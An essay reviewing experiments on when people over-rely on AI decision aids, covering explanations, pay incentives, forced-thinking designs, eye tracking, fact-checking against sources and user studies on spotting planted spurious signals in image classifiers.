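People can predict an AI's answers well without knowing what it relies on. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used artificial line graphs that meant nothing to participants, so that they couldn't rely on the usual shortcuts. A simulated AI sorted the graphs into two classes, and highlighting was meant to show which part of each graph it had used. The 200 participants practised on 20 graphs with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more. Even when the highlighting was completely accurate, only some of them did much better than chance. When asked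 what the AI had used, some of the successful ones described the wrong pattern. Such a person might predict the AI well on familiar cases but not know when to distrust it.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) provides the most direct evidence about the step from predicting a model's answer to making one's own decision, because the same people did both. In the first experiment, 1,250 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments for a flat fee of $2.50. A comparison group had no model. The other participants first guessed what a model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. The model had two inputs for some participants and eight for others. Some could see the weight on each input, while others saw only which inputs the model used. For the apartments in the main comparison,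 the models made identical predictions, so only their presentation differed.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that people who could see the weights of the two-input model were the best at predicting its output. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did, although doing so would have made their own estimates more accurate. For an apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the models priced far too high, people who could see the weights made less accurate estimates than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices showed the same pattern.

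Guessing the model's prediction first might have caused the problem by fixing a high price in people's minds, so a later experiment dropped that step. People who saw the weights were still worse at correcting the model's mistakes, unless an on-screen message warned them that the apartment was unusual.

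## Task difficulty, bonuses and assigned roles

The people who estimated apartment prices were paid a flat $2.50, so they earned nothing extra by studying the model's weights. That may matter, because checking an AI's answer takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) use an account from behavioural economics in which people make that effort when they expect it to improve their accuracy enough to be worthwhile. They offer this as an alternative to the view that overreliance is an inevitable result of how people think.

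Suppose a loan officer can handle an application in three ways. She can accept the AI's answer, which is right 80% of the time and costs her no effort. She can ignore the AI and work through the whole file, which makes her right 90% of the time but takes effort that she values at 8 cents. Or she can use a chart like Dana's to find the entries worth checking, which also makes her right 90% of the time and takes 3 cents' worth of effort. If a correct decision earns her 20 cents, accepting brings in 0.80 × 20 = 16 cents on average, and checking with the chart brings in 0.90 × 20 − 3 = 15 cents. She accepts. Here is how her average gain, in cents, changes with the circumstances:

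| Circumstances | Accept | Work through the file | Check with the chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 16 | 10 | 15 |
| A correct decision earns 50 cents | 40 | 37 | 42 |
| The chart is easier to read (1 cent of effort) | 16 | 10 | 17 |
| The file is very short (1 cent of effort with or without the chart) | 16 | 17 | 17 |

A larger bonus or a clearer chart makes it best for a person to check the AI's answer. If the file is very short, they would check the answer anyway, so the chart makes no difference. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

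Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, write the rule as a formula. A person accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI) ≥ P(human) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

Here P(AI) and P(human) are the chances that the AI and the person are right, λ is the cost of the person's effort, γ is the reward for a correct answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. They wrote it for the choice between accepting an answer and working alone, but the same arithmetic applies to checking with a chart. In the first row of the table, the right-hand side is 0.90 − 3/20 = 0.75, which is below 0.80, so the officer accepts. With a 50-cent reward it is 0.84, so she checks. In the first case she accepts all of the AI's mistakes, even if she knows exactly how often it makes them.

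### Mazes of three sizes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 online workers. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to say which one the start connected to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It usually explained its suggestion by highlighting a path from the start to that exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could catch the mistake.

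The first study varied task difficulty. Of its 340 participants, half solved small mazes (10 × 10 squares) and medium ones (25 × 25), and the other half solved large ones (50 × 50). Within each half, some people saw only the AI's suggestion and others also saw the path.

The second study varied how hard the explanation was to read. The researchers recruited another 170 people and gave them the path in words ("left, up, right, up…"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They compared this group with the 170 people from the first study who had seen the highlighted path.

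In the fourth study, 114 people solved large mazes, earning 1 cent for each correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

| What differed | Maze | Higher overreliance with | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty, no explanation | Medium or small | Medium maze | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| Highlighted path or none | Small | No clear difference | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
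| Highlighted path or none | Medium | No clear difference | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| Highlighted path or none | Large | No path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| Path in words or highlighted | Medium | Words | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
| Path in words or highlighted | Large | Words | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents | Large | 1 cent | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |

The differences appear to be log odds, the usual scale for models of yes/no outcomes; they are not percentage points. If so, a difference of 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong exit in a large maze were nearly six times as high without the highlighted path as with it, and 0.93 means the odds were about two and a half times as high with the small bonus.

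These results mostly fit the account. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves, but it reduced overreliance in large ones. The fourth study found this reduction again. A written description of the path was no better than no explanation. The only failed prediction was that the highlighted path would help in medium mazes.

A third, exploratory study tested whether overreliance could fall to zero. In one version, the highlighted path stopped where the AI had gone through a wall. In another, the path turned blue from that point on, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. That is a small sample, however, and each person saw only about three wrong suggestions. The blue line is also more of an error warning than an explanation, and an AI that could detect where it had broken the rules could presumably correct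 its answer.

The fifth study measured the value of explanations by how many credits people would give up to get them. Its 76 participants repeatedly chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation as well for fewer credits. The first offer with an explanation was 50 credits. If someone accepted it, the next offer fell to 25, and if they refused, it rose to 75. Five choices gave an estimate of how much each person would give up. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones, and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for a written explanation. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most 10 cents.

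There are gaps between these results and the theory. In the first three studies, participants received a flat $4 regardless of accuracy. If money were the only benefit, they should have accepted every suggestion. Some said that they enjoyed the mazes, and enjoyment may have partly motivated them, as rewards do in the theory. The researchers also measured overreliance rather than how closely people read the explanations, so the 50-cent bonus may have led people to follow the highlighted path more carefully, or just to solve more of the maze themselves.

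Mazes are also unusually favourable to explanations, because people can tell whether the AI is right by checking that the highlighted path legally reaches the exit. Dana can't use the chart to prove the AI right or wrong in this way. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their theory may not apply to explanations that give only a rough idea of how an AI reached its answer. They also suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in some earlier experiments because checking them took about as much work as doing the task.

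### Paying people to disagree with the AI

Holstein and colleagues tried paying for effort directly. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence level, but no explanation. They could accept the answer or click through to a second screen and choose a category themselves.

One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. A second earned 3 pence, plus another 3 pence if they had chosen the category themselves. A third earned 3 pence, plus another 6 pence if they had chosen the category themselves and the AI's confidence was low for that photograph. All three groups could earn at most £1.80 per person from correct answers.

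| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer directly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same for all correct answers | 50.5% | 64.3% |
| Extra for choosing oneself | 13.0% | 63.2% |
| Extra only when the AI's confidence was low | 19.9% | 65.3% |

Accepting the AI's answer directly meant giving up the bonus, and both bonuses greatly reduced direct acceptance. Some people collected the bonus without thinking independently. One explained that they would take the extra payment "if I was pretty sure and the AI backed it up." Participants who could get the bonus on every photograph chose to answer for themselves and then gave the AI's answer 45% of the time, compared with 17% in the group without a bonus. Some of those matches must have been honest agreement, but the difference suggests that many were not.

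The targeted bonus seems more promising. On photographs where people usually do better than the AI, accuracy was 57.3% with this bonus and 49.9% with no bonus. Holstein and colleagues overstate how certain the gains are, though. The overall gain in accuracy was only 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, that would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, far from significant, but they report 5.04. The significance seems to come from how they weighted the data. The fall in direct acceptance was more than ten times as large as the accuracy gain and doesn't depend on the weighting.

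### Money and "I don't know"

A bonus for accuracy gives people no information about which of the AI's answers are wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and the AI nearly always got them wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

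Three of the experiments varied participants' access to the AI and whether money was at stake. When it was, a correct answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one lost 10 cents, and "I don't know" cost nothing. In the first experiment (812 people), participants read these rules once, at the start. In the second (843 people), a reminder appeared with every question. In the third (853 people), the AI's answer appeared automatically instead of on request.

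| Experiment | Response | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules stated once | "I don't know" | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| | Correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Reminder each time | "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| | Correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Automatic advice | "I don't know" | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| | Correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

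People relied on the AI less when money was at stake. When advice was optional, they asked for it on fewer questions (4.93 out of 6 instead of 5.44 in the first experiment, and 4.53 instead of 5.27 in the second), and in all three experiments they gave more correct answers. Even with money at stake, people with AI said "I don't know" far less often than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that access to AI would weaken the effect of money on admitting ignorance, but it didn't in any of the three experiments, and the two effects seemed to be independent.

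This behavior cost people money. Under these rules, answering pays only if the chance of being right is above 50%, and declining costs nothing. By a rough calculation from the published averages, people with both AI and stakes lost about 6 cents per question, compared with about 1 cent for people with stakes and no AI.

The effort-and-benefit account can explain this if people act on the accuracy they expect rather than the accuracy they get. In the first of these three experiments, people who had access to the AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average. Someone with a 73.5% chance of being right would gain about 5 cents per answer. So larger rewards may do little for people who don't suspect that the AI is wrong. But this experiment is an extreme case, because the AI was almost never right and there was no explanation that could have revealed its mistakes.

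### How researchers pay participants

If pay affects reliance, differences in pay between studies make their results harder to compare. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which online workers made decisions with AI. Fifty-two studies mentioned a bonus, 47 of them along with a base payment. Most of the rest mentioned only a base payment (the review reports 41 such studies, but its other counts imply 36). Eight did not mention incentives.

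Some studies paid a bonus for each correct answer, some paid only above a certain accuracy, and others picked one answer at random and paid if it was correct. A few deducted money for mistakes. Researchers rarely explained how they chose the amounts, and only 12 of the 97 papers discussed how incentives might have affected the results. In at least one study, participants believed that at least the top half would receive a bonus for thorough work, but everyone received it.

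Pooling a study that pays a flat fee with one that pays 50 cents per correct answer mixes people who had quite different reasons to read an explanation. A bonus can encourage people to read an explanation, but it can also give them a reason to avoid one that might reveal something inconvenient.

Few experiments vary only the payment, and they measure different outcomes. Kaur and colleagues contrast the maze result with an earlier experiment in which the amount at stake did not affect how much people trusted a model.

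### Making people think first

A designer can make effort harder to avoid instead of rewarding it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such designs, which they call "cognitive forcing functions". One made people click a button to see the AI's advice, another made them give their own answer first and then let them revise it, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for the advice. For the loan officer, these designs would make accepting the AI's answer slower or less convenient, but mostly wouldn't change the effort of checking it.

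The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. They had to choose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient for 75% of the meals. It listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrate. Participants received $2.50, and the best performer in each batch received a $3 bonus.

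| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The three designs together reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points and did not differ significantly from one another. But when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. They were also no more accurate overall than people who saw the advice immediately, and they found the system more complex. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong.

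Buçinca and colleagues also split participants into high and low groups by need for cognition, a personality trait defined as the disposition to enjoy effortful thinking. Questionnaires measure it with statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems." They concluded that the high group benefited more from the forcing designs.

The support for this comes from the meals the AI got wrong, and it depends on which measure of accuracy is used. Accuracy in choosing both the ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% in the high group and from 3% to 6% in the low group. Only the first increase was statistically significant, but the difference between the two increases is about 6 points, with a standard error of roughly 4, so it could be chance. Accuracy in choosing the ingredient alone rose almost equally in both groups (from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26%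 in the low group). The first maze study tested whether need for cognition changed the effect of a highlighted path in large mazes and found no clear evidence that it did.

It is also unclear whether the forcing designs make people read explanations. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, used learning as a test, reasoning that people who think about an explanation should remember what it taught them. Participants judged which of two meals had more of a given nutrient, then later answered a new question that depended on the same fact (for example, that avocados are fatty). The researchers measured learning as a share of the largest possible gain in accuracy.

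People who saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people without AI who only found out whether they were right (0.21 and 0.19). Giving their own answer before seeing the recommendation and explanation didn't help either (0.12 and 0.16). But people who saw the explanation without a recommendation, and had to work out which meal it favoured, learned much more (0.34 and 0.14). A replication supported this result.

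Gajos and Mamykina raise the possibility that answering first reduces overreliance by making people stick to their own view rather than study the AI's reasons. They also note that in the explanation-only version, arrows on the screen pointed to the explanation instead of the recommended answer, which may have drawn people's attention to it. In this version, people high in need for cognition learned more than people low in it (0.39 and 0.26, p = 0.02). This is clearer evidence of unequal benefits than the first experiment gave, but the AI here was always right, so the result doesn't show who would be better at catching mistakes.

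### A job title and a bad record

Outside experiments, people often have reasons other than bonuses to be careful, such as a professional role and the possibility that they may have to justify a mistake. Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, tried to imitate this in a study of contract review by recruiting people with legal or administrative training who worked in legal jobs. Each person read up to six non-disclosure agreements and judged whether a statement agreed with the contract, contradicted it or concerned something it didn't mention. After a delay, they could choose to see an AI's answer and its confidence.

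In a second version of the task, the researchers told participants that they were paralegal assistants at a corporate law firm and showed them a made-up record of "their" past errors, with consequences such as lawsuits against a client. This version also added an "I don't know" option. To discourage participants from overusing it, some of the records said that a superior had reprimanded them for indecision.

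| | Original version | With role, record and "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to see the AI's answer (out of 6) | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Correct when the AI was right | 76.0% | 77.3% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 28.1% | 14.3% |
| Answered "I don't know" | – | 3.3% |

People given the role consulted the AI less and caught fewer of its mistakes, but the role may not be the cause, because the three additions could have had different effects. A professional role might make people more careful, a record of errors might make them doubt their own judgement, and the reprimand might push them into answering when they were unsure. The "I don't know" option also changes the scores directly, because someone who would have guessed correctly can now decline. Even large effects could cancel each other out. To isolate the role, researchers would have to give everyone the same record and answer options,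 then randomly assign the job description to half of them.

The samples are also too small to support a firm conclusion. Each version had 35 to 40 participants, and the AI was wrong on only about one contract in ten, so the fall from 28.1% to 14.3% probably reflects a few dozen decisions. When the researchers added feedback after each answer and changed nothing else, the figure went back up to 26.9%. They were trying to make the task realistic rather than to measure the effect of a role. Neither version in the table included highlights or similar examples, so the comparison can't show whether a role makes people read such explanations more closely.

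Experiments on accountability alone are rare, and the best-known ones predate modern AI. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly scenarios in which relying on automated aids instead of looking for other information could lead to mistakes. Imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect on their performance. The researchers then looked separately at pilots who said they felt accountable, but that feeling wasn't randomly assigned, so these pilots may have been more conscientious to begin with.

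By contrast, a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found, according to Marcoccia and colleagues' summary, that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their overreliance on an automated aid, including errors in which they followed a recommendation despite evidence against it. Professional pilots may already feel responsible enough that an experimenter's instruction adds little, but comparing two separate experiments can't establish that. In a similar experiment with loan officers, researchers would tell one randomly chosen group that a supervisor will ask them to justify their decisions. They would keep the pay and the chart the same for everyone and record how long each person spends on the chart.

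## When people read an explanation and when they skip it

Researchers who offer bonuses or impose delays expect that people will otherwise skip explanations. But in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) planned to test how the format of an explanation affects trust in an AI, and assumed that participants would read every explanation in detail. When they found that many hadn't, they set their original questions aside and tried to work out when people read explanations.

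### Predicting who will drop out

Participants saw the records of 15 students from a Portuguese dataset, with details such as grades, family background and unpaid tuition. For each record, they predicted whether the student would graduate or drop out, then saw an AI's prediction and gave a final answer. The stated goal of the predictions was to direct extra support to students who would otherwise drop out. The AI was right about 11 of the 15 students, and participants got no feedback on their answers.

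The analysis covers 283 online participants, of whom 72 saw only the AI's prediction. The rest also saw a feature attribution in one of three formats: 74 saw green and red highlighting on the student's record, 63 saw a bar chart much like Dana's, and 74 saw a written explanation that ChatGPT had produced from the scores.

The median time for the final answer was 5.9 seconds (the mean was 13.2), and in 44.8% of cases people took less than 5 seconds. One of the written explanations is about 250 words long and takes roughly a minute to read.

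When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. They switched in 48% of cases where the AI was right and 34% where it was wrong. Both reading time and switching varied with the format:

| Format | Time for final answer, relative to no explanation | Odds of switching when the AI disagreed, relative to no explanation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighting | 1.9 | 1.5 (0.6 to 3.4) |
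| Bar chart | 3.2 | 4.9 (1.2 to 20.7) |
| Written explanation | 4.0 | 6.5 (2.0 to 21.7) |

Spillner and colleagues report an odds ratio of 6.5 for switching among people with written explanations, but they describe these people as 6.5 times as likely to switch. A rise from 35% to 78%, for example, multiplies the odds by about 6.5 but only about doubles the likelihood. The intervals are also very wide, and the 6.5 applies to people with no prior experience of AI. For people with experience, the same model implies an odds ratio of about 1.8.

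The written explanations persuaded people but didn't help them tell good advice from bad. When given these explanations, participants without AI experience followed the AI in 76.7% of the disagreements where it was right and 73.3% of those where it was wrong. Some of the differences between formats in the table could be differences between rounds, because the researchers tested highlighting and no explanation in a first round with scripted predictions, and the other two formats in a later round with a real model.

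### An instruction hidden in an explanation

As an attention test in the later round, the researchers hid an instruction in one of the explanations to choose the incorrect answer for that student, against both the student's data and the AI's prediction. Of the people who saw it, 87% failed the test. The researchers immediately concluded that almost nobody had taken the tasks seriously and that the study data were useless for their original questions.

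Other results didn't fit that conclusion. Only 8.7% failed an ordinary attention question in the final questionnaire, and the researchers had already excluded them. People who gave their first answer in under 2 seconds were right 65.4% of the time, about the same as those who took more than 20 seconds (64.6%) and well above the 50% expected from random clicking. Overall accuracy was 65.5% before people saw the AI's prediction and 72.3% afterwards. In an earlier lab study, people who did the task in person also scored a little under 70%. Final accuracy is weaker evidence of effort, because anyone who accepted every prediction would have scored 73%.

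The result was partly due to the test itself. It happened to be in the easiest case of the set, where every participant had chosen the correct answer and the AI agreed, so there was little left to learn from the explanation. Passing the test also meant giving up a correct answer, so someone who read the instruction and took it for a glitch would have failed too. The 87% figure shows that most people don't read an explanation closely when it accompanies an easy, expected prediction, but it is little evidence of how they treat an explanation of a surprising one.

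### Does disagreement make people read?

Spillner and colleagues hypothesise that people become interested in an explanation when they have a reason to question the AI's answer, such as when it differs from their own. This fits the effort-and-benefit account, since people gain little from an explanation of an answer they already accept.

Response times also suggest that people read less of an explanation when the AI agrees with their first answer. When it agreed, they took only 54% as long to give their final answer as when it disagreed (interval 48% to 62%). People who had no explanation to read were also faster when the AI agreed, presumably because they had less to reconsider, so less reading can't account for the whole difference. But a written explanation made the final answer take about four times as long whether or not the AI agreed, so the time the explanation added must also have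 roughly halved when the AI agreed.

The analysis was exploratory, because the researchers formed the hypothesis after seeing the failed attention test and then examined it in the same data. Disagreement also wasn't random. The AI would have disagreed with people more often about students whose records were hard to judge, and people may spend longer on those cases for reasons other than the disagreement.

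The same team had already used a method that could separate the two. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023), 80 people guessed whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest. A simulated AI then contradicted a random selection of their answers. But the researchers timed the review of all ten songs together, so the results don't show whether people spent longer on explanations that contradicted them. Repeating the experiment and timing each song separately would test the hypothesis directly.

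In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used eye tracking to record where 19 intensive-care doctors looked in a simulated ward. The doctors chose drug doses for patients with sepsis, then saw an AI's recommendation alongside four kinds of explanation. Some recommendations were deliberately unsafe, with extreme doses.

The doctors looked at the AI's screen much more when the recommendation was unsafe (an average of 962 fixations, against 704 when it was safe), but nearly all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference that was not significant, although the sample was too small to rule out a real one. Doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they had looked at it.

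The doctors also managed well without studying the explanations. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on all 38 doctors in the experiment, reports that they would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. A doctor who can see that a dose is dangerous may not care why the AI chose it. Disagreement probably makes people read an explanation only if they think it could change their mind or settle the question.

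In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (Han, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), 56 clinically trained people judged whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs. Half could open a card with instructions on which part of the image to check and what to look for. When the AI was wrong, people with access to the card looked back and forth between the AI's advice and the image 8.5 times per case, compared with 6.0 times for people without it. They also spent about 0.9 seconds longer looking at the image.

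Both groups looked back and forth more when the AI was wrong than when it was right. But the AI gave wrong advice on the same six images for everyone, so those images may have been harder to read. The card's effect is more convincing because the card was assigned at random. The card gave people a way to check the AI's answer but no further argument for it.

### Checking the AI against its sources

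Someone who doubts an AI's answer can often go to the original evidence instead of the explanation. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave people both options. Their 208 online participants each assessed eight claims, such as that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics. For each claim, they saw a language model's verdict (true or false), its certainty as a percentage and an explanation. They could also click to open two short documents that the model had based its verdict on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. The verdict was wrong for four of the eight claims.

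The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of explanation. One gave reasons for the verdict, another gave reasons for the model's level of certainty, and the third, a control, only restated the verdict and the percentage. After each decision, participants ticked the sources of information they had based it on.

| | Reasons for verdict | Reasons for certainty | Restatement only | Everyone |
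|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions based on the evidence | 71.0% | 64.8% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Decisions based on the explanation | 61.4% | 59.5% | 34.4% | 51.8% |
| People who opened both documents for every claim | 57% | 55% | 83% | 64% |
| Wrong verdicts accepted | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% | 35.7% |

The overall gap between evidence and explanation is misleadingly large because a third of the participants had no real explanation to use. Among participants who saw reasons for the model's certainty, the gap was not significant.

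Still, people consulted the evidence far more than in earlier studies, where only 10% to 28% clicked links to sources. Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that their documents were easier to reach because they opened on the same screen. Fact-checking may also have seemed more important than the questions in those studies.

Real explanations made people less likely to open all the documents. This effect is causal because explanations were assigned at random. The explanations quoted or summarised parts of the evidence, so some people may have felt they had already seen enough. Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) showed a similar shift, as people given explanations looked more at the AI's advice and less intensely at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking. The cards in the X-ray experiment had the opposite effect,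 perhaps because they showed people where to look but not what they would find. In the fact-checking study, opening fewer documents did no obvious harm, as the three groups did not differ significantly in how many wrong verdicts they accepted.

### Why evidence may not have caused the disagreement

A later version of the fact-checking study is a chapter in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), submitted in July. It adds that people agreed with the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence, compared with 64% when they hadn't.

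Across the study, people who trusted the AI less used the evidence more. This doesn't show that reading the evidence made them more critical of the AI, because participants chose when to use it, and people who already doubt a verdict have more reason to check. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed."

An invented example shows how far this could go. Suppose that people make 200 decisions and are suspicious of the AI's verdict in half of them. Suppose also that the evidence never changes anyone's mind:

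| Initial reaction to the verdict | Decisions | Decisions that use the evidence | Agreement with the AI, with or without evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 100 | 85 | 40% |
| Not suspicious | 100 | 50 | 70% |

Among the 135 decisions that use the evidence, people agree with the AI in 34 + 35 = 69, or 51%. Among the other 65, they agree in 6 + 35 = 41, or 63%. These figures nearly match the real ones, even though the evidence in this example has no effect.

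The real evidence probably changed some minds, since participants described spotting contradictions between the documents and the AI's verdict. But the comparison can't show how many. It also relies on what people reported after deciding, and those who rejected a verdict may have been more likely to cite the evidence as their reason. To measure the effect, researchers would have to make the documents available for a random selection of claims.

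Self-selection can also increase agreement with an AI. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, a 2026 experiment, found that people who asked for an AI's advice followed it more often than people who saw it automatically, whether or not the advice was right. The researchers attribute this to uncertainty, because the people who asked were unsure of their own answers. People who consult a source can therefore be more likely to agree with the AI when they doubt themselves, but less likely when they doubt the AI.

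### An instruction against the user's own judgement

In the fact-checking study, the instructions said the explanations were meant to help participants decide how to interpret the AI's prediction. They told participants to read the explanation and said they could check the evidence "if you want to". Even so, participants based at least as many decisions on the optional evidence as on the explanation. The wording didn't stop them from deciding for themselves where the useful information was, but the study doesn't show how much it mattered, because everyone received essentially the same instructions.

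Changing the task may have had more influence. Warren and colleagues first asked people to judge whether each claim was true or false. In three pilot sessions, people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's verdict and explanation, because they could answer without them. The researchers then asked people to decide whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and gave them five minutes per claim. Two further participants paid more attention to the AI. Only five people took part in these sessions, and either change could have been responsible, but it makes sense that people would look more at the AI's reasoning when they have to decide whether to use its verdict.

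Telling people that a decision is important may not make them check more carefully. The X-ray experiment also varied the background text. Half of the participants read that a mistake could delay treatment, and the other half read that the case was routine. The difference in wording didn't significantly affect how often they looked back at the image or how long they spent on it. With only 14 people in each combination of text and explanation, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, and Han and colleagues didn't check whether participants had noticed the difference in risk. The text also didn't mention what participants could learn from the explanation.

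A more specific stated purpose could give people a reason to read an explanation even when they agree with the AI. This matters most for mistakes that the user and the AI share. If a loan officer and a model both underrate part-time workers, they will tend to agree about those applicants, and the officer will see no reason to look at the chart.

In the student study, for example, the 250-word explanation was for a student whom the AI expected to graduate. Its last paragraph lists some factors that counted against the student, including being male. Participants who had already chosen "graduate" had little reason to read that far, and those who did might have seen gender as just another useful predictor. If the instructions had said that the explanation could show whether the AI treated men and women differently, that paragraph would have been worth reading even for participants who agreed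 with the AI.

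## Inspecting a model with and without knowing what fault to look for

Telling people in the student study to look for gender bias would not have helped if the explanation had left out gender. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether a warning helps people inspecting a model and whether explanations contain any sign of a fault for them to find.

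In their motivating example, an engineer has to check a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Nobody has told her that the model relies on a hospital tag in the corner of the image. The tag is a spurious signal, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to it.

### Planting a fault

The researchers created the faults themselves so they could be certain which models were faulty. They took hand X-rays that a model has to sort into five stages of growth and pasted a hospital tag onto every training image from the pre-puberty stage. A model trained on these images can learn to identify pre-puberty by the tag instead of by bone development. In other versions, the researchers added a striped pattern or blurred the background, which is much harder to see. They also planted these signals in knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

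A model trained this way might still ignore the tag, so the researchers measured its reliance with a "spurious score". They took images without the tag that the model had not classified as pre-puberty, added the tag, and checked how often the answer changed:

spurious score = P(answer is "pre-puberty" with the tag, given a different answer without it)

If 900 out of 1,000 X-rays switch to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. A model counted as faulty if it scored above 0.85 for any of the three signals, and sound if it scored below 0.1 for all three and every class.

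### Ratings with and without a warning

In the user study, 200 people rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed model for deployment, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly assigned people to two groups and told only one group about potential spurious signals. They compared three kinds of explanation with a control condition in which people saw only the model's predictions:

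- a feature attribution, shown as highlighting on the photograph
- concept scores, which rated how much the answer depended on ideas such as floppy ears
- influential training examples, the training photographs that had most affected how the model handled this one

These are the median ratings. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result, apparently in comparison with the control condition.

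| What people saw | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Training examples | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that concept scores were the only kind of explanation that led people to reject the faulty model conclusively, and only when people had received the warning.

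The first half of that conclusion depends on treating a median of 3 as a failure. People who had no warning gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation and 4 with none, and all three differences were significant. With feature attributions or concept scores, they also rated the faulty model a point lower than the sound one. So these explanations may have made people doubt the faulty model, though not enough to reject it. That interpretation doesn't fit training examples, because people who saw them also gave the sound model a 3.

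I'm less convinced that the warning helped. Among people with concept scores, it lowered the median rating of the faulty model from 3 to 2 and of the sound model from 4 to 3, so the gap between them stayed at one point. The warning may have made these people stricter without making them better at telling the models apart. The warning didn't widen the gap for any other kind of explanation either, and people who were warned but saw only predictions rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

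Medians on a five-point scale are crude and may hide changes in the averages. The published tests compare kinds of explanation with one another and with the control condition, but they don't test the effect of the warning. The paper also doesn't give the number of people behind each of the 16 medians, some of which could easily have shifted by a point through chance.

It is also unclear how specific the warning was. Adebayo and colleagues describe it once as telling people about "potential spurious signals" and elsewhere as giving them prior knowledge of the signal. A warning that a model might rely on something irrelevant is much less specific than a warning that it might rely on a tag in the corner.

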